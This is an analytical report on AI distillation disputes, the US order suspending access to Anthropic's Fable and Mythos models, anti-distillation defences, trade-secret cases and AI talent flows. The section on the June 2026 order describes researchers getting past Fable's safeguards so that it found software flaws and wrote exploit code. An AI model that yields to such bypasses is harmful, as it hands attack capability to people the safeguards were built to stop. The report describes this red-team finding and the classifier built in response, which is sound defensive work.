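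Nobody could train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like K3 from scratch in five weeks and have it ready for sale, but a company could add a final stage of training in that time. So the joke counts against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but Fable's answers could still have improved K3.

Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, also denied that K3 was a distilled copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026) reports that Huang credited the company's own designs, including an optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights during training). He said it got as much from 20 trillion tokens as others got from 40 trillion. Outside researchers have praised some of K3's design. Li also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3's weights as bad for investment in AI, accepted that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

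The Chinese government denies the charge and defends the practice. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce says the accusations lack evidence and adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The Associated Press (2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation common practice and threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press.

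The ministry's point about American companies is partly true. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, a San Francisco company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids competitors to train on it.

Chinese companies could also improve their models without copying the outputs of American ones. DeepSeek published experiments in which reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to copy, raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71%. Other developers could then use the method. Chinese companies publish much of their research, so each can build on the others' work as well as on American papers.

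A developer can also buy training data. Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems, model answers and grading criteria, then sell these to AI companies. In October 2025 Mercor said it was paying these contractors more than $1.5 million a day. This work codifies, on a commercial scale, judgements that experts would otherwise pass on only to junior colleagues. A model trained on such data may resemble a rival trained on similar material, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Outsiders cannot see how much of this data the six Chinese companies buy.

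### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some of their models, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a rough guide to China's position. Measurements of this lag use quite different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the longest tasks the models can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers computer security. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka counts the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score as an open one.

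| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla, task length | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American one (Amazon Ergo), same day | 177 days |

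Epoch AI's two figures for the lag differ because they define catching up differently. The shorter lag ends when the older closed model is no longer clearly better than the open one, allowing for error in the scores, while the longer lag ends only when the open model scores higher. SemiAnalysis scores each model against the best of its period, to allow for the changing difficulty of the tests.

The true lag is probably longer than the shortest figures. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later.

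A three-month lag could result from heavy distillation, or from good research without any distillation. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, before the campaigns in the advisory began, while DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the following January. Meta had used about 12 times as much computing power as DeepSeek used for V3, by Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek needed some combination of better methods and better data to make up for having less computing power, and the lag does not show how much each contributed.

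How much time distillation saved Moonshot depends on how far behind it would have been in November without Claude's answers. Distillation saved it 86 days if it would have been 150 days behind, but only six if it would have been 70 days behind. Nobody has published an estimate. The average lag in Epoch AI's index was slightly longer in early 2026 than in the years before, four months instead of three, even though the alleged distillation campaigns had grown. That counts a little against distillation as the main reason for the short lag, but American companies may have been improving faster.

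### Defences and what they cost

American companies' first defence is to check who their customers are and look for suspicious traffic. Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one ability, and shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies. It detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax still made more than 13 million exchanges in all. Blocking an account does not remove the answers its owner has already saved.

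A second approach is to hide the reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only a summary since it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Google, whose model's visible reasoning was used to train s1, switched to summaries in 2025. Developers complained that they could no longer see where the model had gone wrong. Hiding reasoning removes some of the best training material, but the final answers and code remain available because customers pay for them.

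Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Yash Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon showed in 2025 that changing how a teacher model selects its words could make students learn much less from its reasoning, but this also lowered the teacher's accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to alter only the sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on most. It found that training a small student on a teacher's reasoning made the student give weight to more of the same sentences as the teacher. Altering those sentences might therefore disrupt the student's learning most with the fewest changes.

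The September advisory recommends a targeted version, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The CIA did something similar in the 1980s when it fed faulty chips to Soviet buyers. This can hurt honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake. If a company serves a million customers and wrongly flags one in a thousand, 1,000 of them get worse answers without knowing it.

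Another method, watermarking, is meant to prove that copying took place. A developer can make its model favour certain words in a hidden statistical pattern, which a student model trained on its outputs then picks up. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found in 2024 that they could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Watermarking would not prevent copying, but it could settle some disputes about who copied whom.

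American companies have a weaker legal claim than the word "stealing" suggests. Shen quotes experts who pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. A distiller may have broken a contract, but the contract is hard to enforce in China. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, which could cover the use of fraudulent accounts. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a partial precedent, a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote.

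American officials have also threatened investigations and sanctions. Sanctions could make it harder for a Chinese company to buy chips or sell abroad, but they would also affect Americans who use its models. According to China's commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

The surest defence is not to sell the model, so that competitors can't collect its answers. A company that kept each new model to itself for three months would delay anyone training a model on those answers by three months, but it would also lose three months of sales and give its American rivals time to sell something better.

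## Government orders, court cases and career data on AI staff

Anthropic withheld its best models for 18 days in June 2026, but only because the US government left it little choice. The Commerce Department had told the company that no foreigner, including its own foreign staff, could use the models without a licence. The order therefore affected both routes by which AI know-how leaves a company, its models' output and its staff.

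### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so only selected organisations that defend computer systems could use it, while Fable was available to everyone. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

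After officials heard about Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, late in the afternoon of Friday 12 June. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

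On 26 June a second letter let listed American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The letter also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

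### Access treated as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls unprecedented.

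The letter relied on two powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get an item. Neither power expressly treats using a model over the internet as exporting it. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

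The order extended the logic of the deemed export rule from explaining a technology to letting somebody use it. The extension looks strained because a foreigner who asks Fable to repair a program learns almost nothing about how to build Fable. But the repairs can also be used to train another model through distillation. This makes selling a product and teaching a skill harder to separate for AI than they were when the Bucy report ranked them at opposite ends of its scale.

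Officials may have had this in mind. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. The letter itself cited military intelligence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

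Anthropic's main objection was that the order denied foreigners very little. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot in China, and all of them could write the demonstration that had alarmed officials. This result also matters legally. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that under the export law, officials must weigh what foreign countries are already developing, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its test, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

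However, the test covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It shows that this bypass gave an attacker nothing new, but a more complete one might have released more, because Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos. Hoefer's case for acting early is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This would justify a short suspension while officials investigate, but it is a weaker reason for a worldwide rule with no stated end date or criteria for removal.

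Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to the process in a letter of 18 June, asking Lutnick what evidence he had and whether models that remained available had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June over its loss of access (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). The case was still pending when Commerce lifted the order a week later.

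### What an 18-day control can show

The order led Anthropic to withdraw a capability from users all over the world within hours of the letter, which none of the older restrictions could have done. Britain could not recall a spinning machine from Ghent, and Moonshot cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of models like Anthropic's stay in the United States while access to what they can do crosses borders. The withdrawal was possible only because of this arrangement.

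It also turned a rule about foreigners into a ban on everyone. Port officers had to pick out artisans among thousands of emigrants, but they at least saw each person. An AI company sees an account, a payment card and an internet address, each of which can belong to someone other than the user. With several months' notice, Anthropic could have checked passports, but that would have burdened honest customers more than someone using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its models.

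Nobody has shown that the order delayed a rival. It was short, similar models stayed on sale, and it did not erase answers collected before 12 June. Fable was on sale for three days in June and then again from July, which explains why Raschka and Moonshot's employee disagreed about its release. If Moonshot was collecting Fable's answers for Kimi K3, the order removed about half of the five weeks it had. Three days may still have been enough to collect a useful set, given how fast MiniMax switched to a new Claude model.

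In November Commerce published a rule to address a related problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. A data centre can check where a large customer has its headquarters far more easily than Anthropic can check each user's nationality. The obvious way to evade the rule is to use dummy companies, as the Soviet Union's buyers did.

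### Where AI researchers train and work

A restriction on AI staff can only reach people in the country that imposes it. Three studies give an idea of how many people that is. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed Chinese researchers already in the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, sampled authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and sorted them by where they earned their first degree and where they worked.

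| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover, 2025 | 201 authors of five DeepSeek papers from 2024 and early 2025 | 111 had studied and worked only in China; 49 had at some time had a post or place in the United States |
| Carnegie, 2025 | 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 | 87 were still at American institutions |
| MacroPolo, 2024 | Authors of top papers at NeurIPS 2022 | At American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States |

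Most leading Chinese researchers who settle in the United States stay there. Judging from Carnegie's figures, only about 2% of its sample left each year, and not all of them went to China. This is consistent with DeepSeek's staffing, since the company could hire few people from this group and largely did without them. Even a perfectly enforced American exit ban would have affected at most a quarter of DeepSeek's authors, and many of those had spent only a short time abroad.

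The Hoover count probably understates training by foreign institutions. It relies on the institutions listed on papers, so it misses internships that produced no paper. It would also count a researcher who trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as never having left China. The Carnegie sample covers people who were established by 2019, and they may be more settled than those finishing doctorates now. Even a small number of moves can matter. In 2025, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead research on its main AI models.

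MacroPolo's figures show how much American research depends on people whom a nationality rule might affect. Such rules generally exempt citizens and permanent residents, and many of these people have since become one or the other, but those who haven't include much of the next generation of researchers.

### Files taken from Google and xAI

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. Prosecutors said he pasted the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved the notes as PDF files, which got past Google's monitoring until December 2023. Meanwhile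 he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Chhabria found the evidence of theft sufficient, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

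On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The former TSMC engineer who photographed chip files in Taiwan got ten years. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its funds. Ding was appealing by then (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

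Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). If they are right, China gained nothing from the theft. Even a company that used the documents would have needed a chip manufacturer and a team able to run the data centre. The case is better evidence of how long a theft can go unnoticed, because Google took about 19 months to notice, almost as long as TSMC did.

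The two cases brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involve an American rival, OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. It alleged that he had copied files about its Grok models after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he had admitted this in a meeting. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Later that month xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that it had hired several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because it described the employees' alleged actions but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new version.

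The two rulings show what trade-secret law can and cannot do when staff move between competitors. A court will act quickly against a person who seems to have taken files, but it will not assume that a company has stolen a rival's secrets just because it hired the rival's staff.

### What a departing researcher remembers

Much of the know-how in AI research consists of experimental results, and most experiments fail. Suppose a company has 20 ideas for improving how it trains a model, and three of them work. If each test takes two weeks and the company can run four at a time, testing all 20 takes ten weeks. If a researcher who remembers which three worked moves to a competitor, the competitor can test just those three in two weeks. It saves eight weeks and the cost of 17 failed experiments, though some results may not hold for its own model.

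The researcher may also remember settings, such as how quickly to adjust the weights or how much computer code to include in the training data. These are often just a few numbers. Like the advice to wear gloves when assembling a centrifuge, they would fit in a text message, and they are tacit only in that nobody outside has them in writing. Researchers sometimes publish such things themselves. DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, has a section on two methods that didn't work.

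Judgement about what to try next comes from watching many experiments and cannot be sent in a message. TSMC believed Liang Mong-song had given Samsung this kind of judgement when he advised it to skip a generation of chips.

Files and memories therefore need different restrictions. A company can limit who opens its code, record each access and end an employee's access on the day they resign, but none of this affects what the employee has already learned. American trade-secret law can in principle protect knowledge of what does not work, but this protection is very hard to enforce because a competitor leaves no trace when it skips a failed experiment. The only direct way to restrict the use of what someone remembers is to keep them from working for a competitor until that knowledge is out of date.

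### Paid leave, non-competes and passports

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete agreements in Britain, lasting six months for some staff working on its Gemini models and up to a year for senior researchers, who stay on the payroll in the meantime. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said publicly that DeepMind researchers were contacting him in despair over the terms. DeepMind could not enforce such terms in California.

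Paid leave of a few months can be long enough to matter. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, then by the end of six months' leave competitors will have discovered much of what the researcher knew. Remembered results lose value faster than judgement, although a researcher who spends a year away from such a fast-changing field will lose some judgement too. During a year's leave, the company pays a salary for no work and the researcher loses a year of their career, so the best candidates may prefer an employer in California.

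China has restricted travel instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its sale to Meta. Manus had already moved its headquarters to Singapore.

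These limits may keep a few well-known people at home, but the Manus case also gives other founders a reason to leave before they become important and to be careful about returning. Fear of punishment likewise kept British artisans abroad in the 1820s. The limits also cut Chinese researchers off from informal conversation at foreign conferences, although they can still read the papers. None of the reports shows how many people the limits cover or whether any of them would otherwise have left.

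### Compartments and vetting

An AI company can also limit what each employee knows, so that anyone who leaves takes only one part of the method. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security after DeepSeek's success. The company kept some technology on computers with no internet connection and let staff discuss certain projects only with colleagues cleared for them.

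Government warnings support such measures. Governments around the world describe a broad Chinese push to steal technology (Martin and Heijmans, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*, 2026). American intelligence officials say China uses companies and private citizens as well as its own agencies, and sexual entrapment as well as hacking (The Korea Daily, *China AI Espionage*, 2026). These warnings establish a motive and many attempts, but give little idea of how much a particular safeguard would stop.

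The court cases are better evidence for monitoring files than for screening people. Ding began stealing files when a start-up was courting him, three years after he joined Google, so a background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Screening by nationality would not have helped xAI, whose complaint was about OpenAI, another American company. Dividing work into compartments would have limited what either man could open, but it also causes the isolation that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found so damaging in biological weapons programmes. Restricting only the most valuable method to a small secret team does much less harm than dividing up the whole company.

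Suspicion can also drive talented people to a rival country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist links. The United States held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Few scientists are as important as Qian, but many feel unsafe. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Those who volunteered to answer may have been more worried than their colleagues, and Carnegie's finding that 87 out of 100 stayed suggests that many who think about leaving do not go.

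Some restrictions lead people to change employers without leaving the country. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 but stayed in the United States. He said Anthropic's statements about China were a large part of the reason he left. The United States may lose more from students who choose not to come, but none of these studies counts them.

### Know-how held by AI agents

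AI companies increasingly give research tasks to agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out long projects on their own. An agent that runs an experiment normally leaves a log of what it tried, what went wrong and what it did next. Human researchers seldom write down this much, especially about failures. Know-how that departing employees used to carry in their memories is therefore now also stored in files. The company can restrict access to these files, but a thief could copy them.

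If agents run 10,000 experiments and write 50,000 tokens about each, the logs come to 500 million tokens, or about two gigabytes of text. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. A limit on how much data can leave the network in a day would therefore have to be far lower to stop the logs than to stop the weights. Despite their small size, the logs could be useful to a competitor, which could train a model on them or have its own agents read them and list every approach that failed.

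The weights combine the two kinds of knowledge in a new way. A model's skill at research is hard to put into words, but a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy all of it, in those 1,400 gigabytes, in a little over three hours. The thief would still need expensive chips to run the copy, so stealing the weights is more like stealing a machine than hiring a foreman.

An agent is easier to control than an employee in other ways. It can't resign and join a competitor, and the company decides which files it sees and what it keeps between tasks. The people who direct agents may also know less about how each experiment worked, though they see the results of many more. It is too early to say whether they will have more know-how to take with them when they leave, or less.

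Rules about who may use a model will also come to limit who can do research. For two weeks in June, a government order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models, though they could still use the older ones. If agents come to run most experiments, a foreign researcher under such an order will have little left to do and a good reason to look for work in another country.
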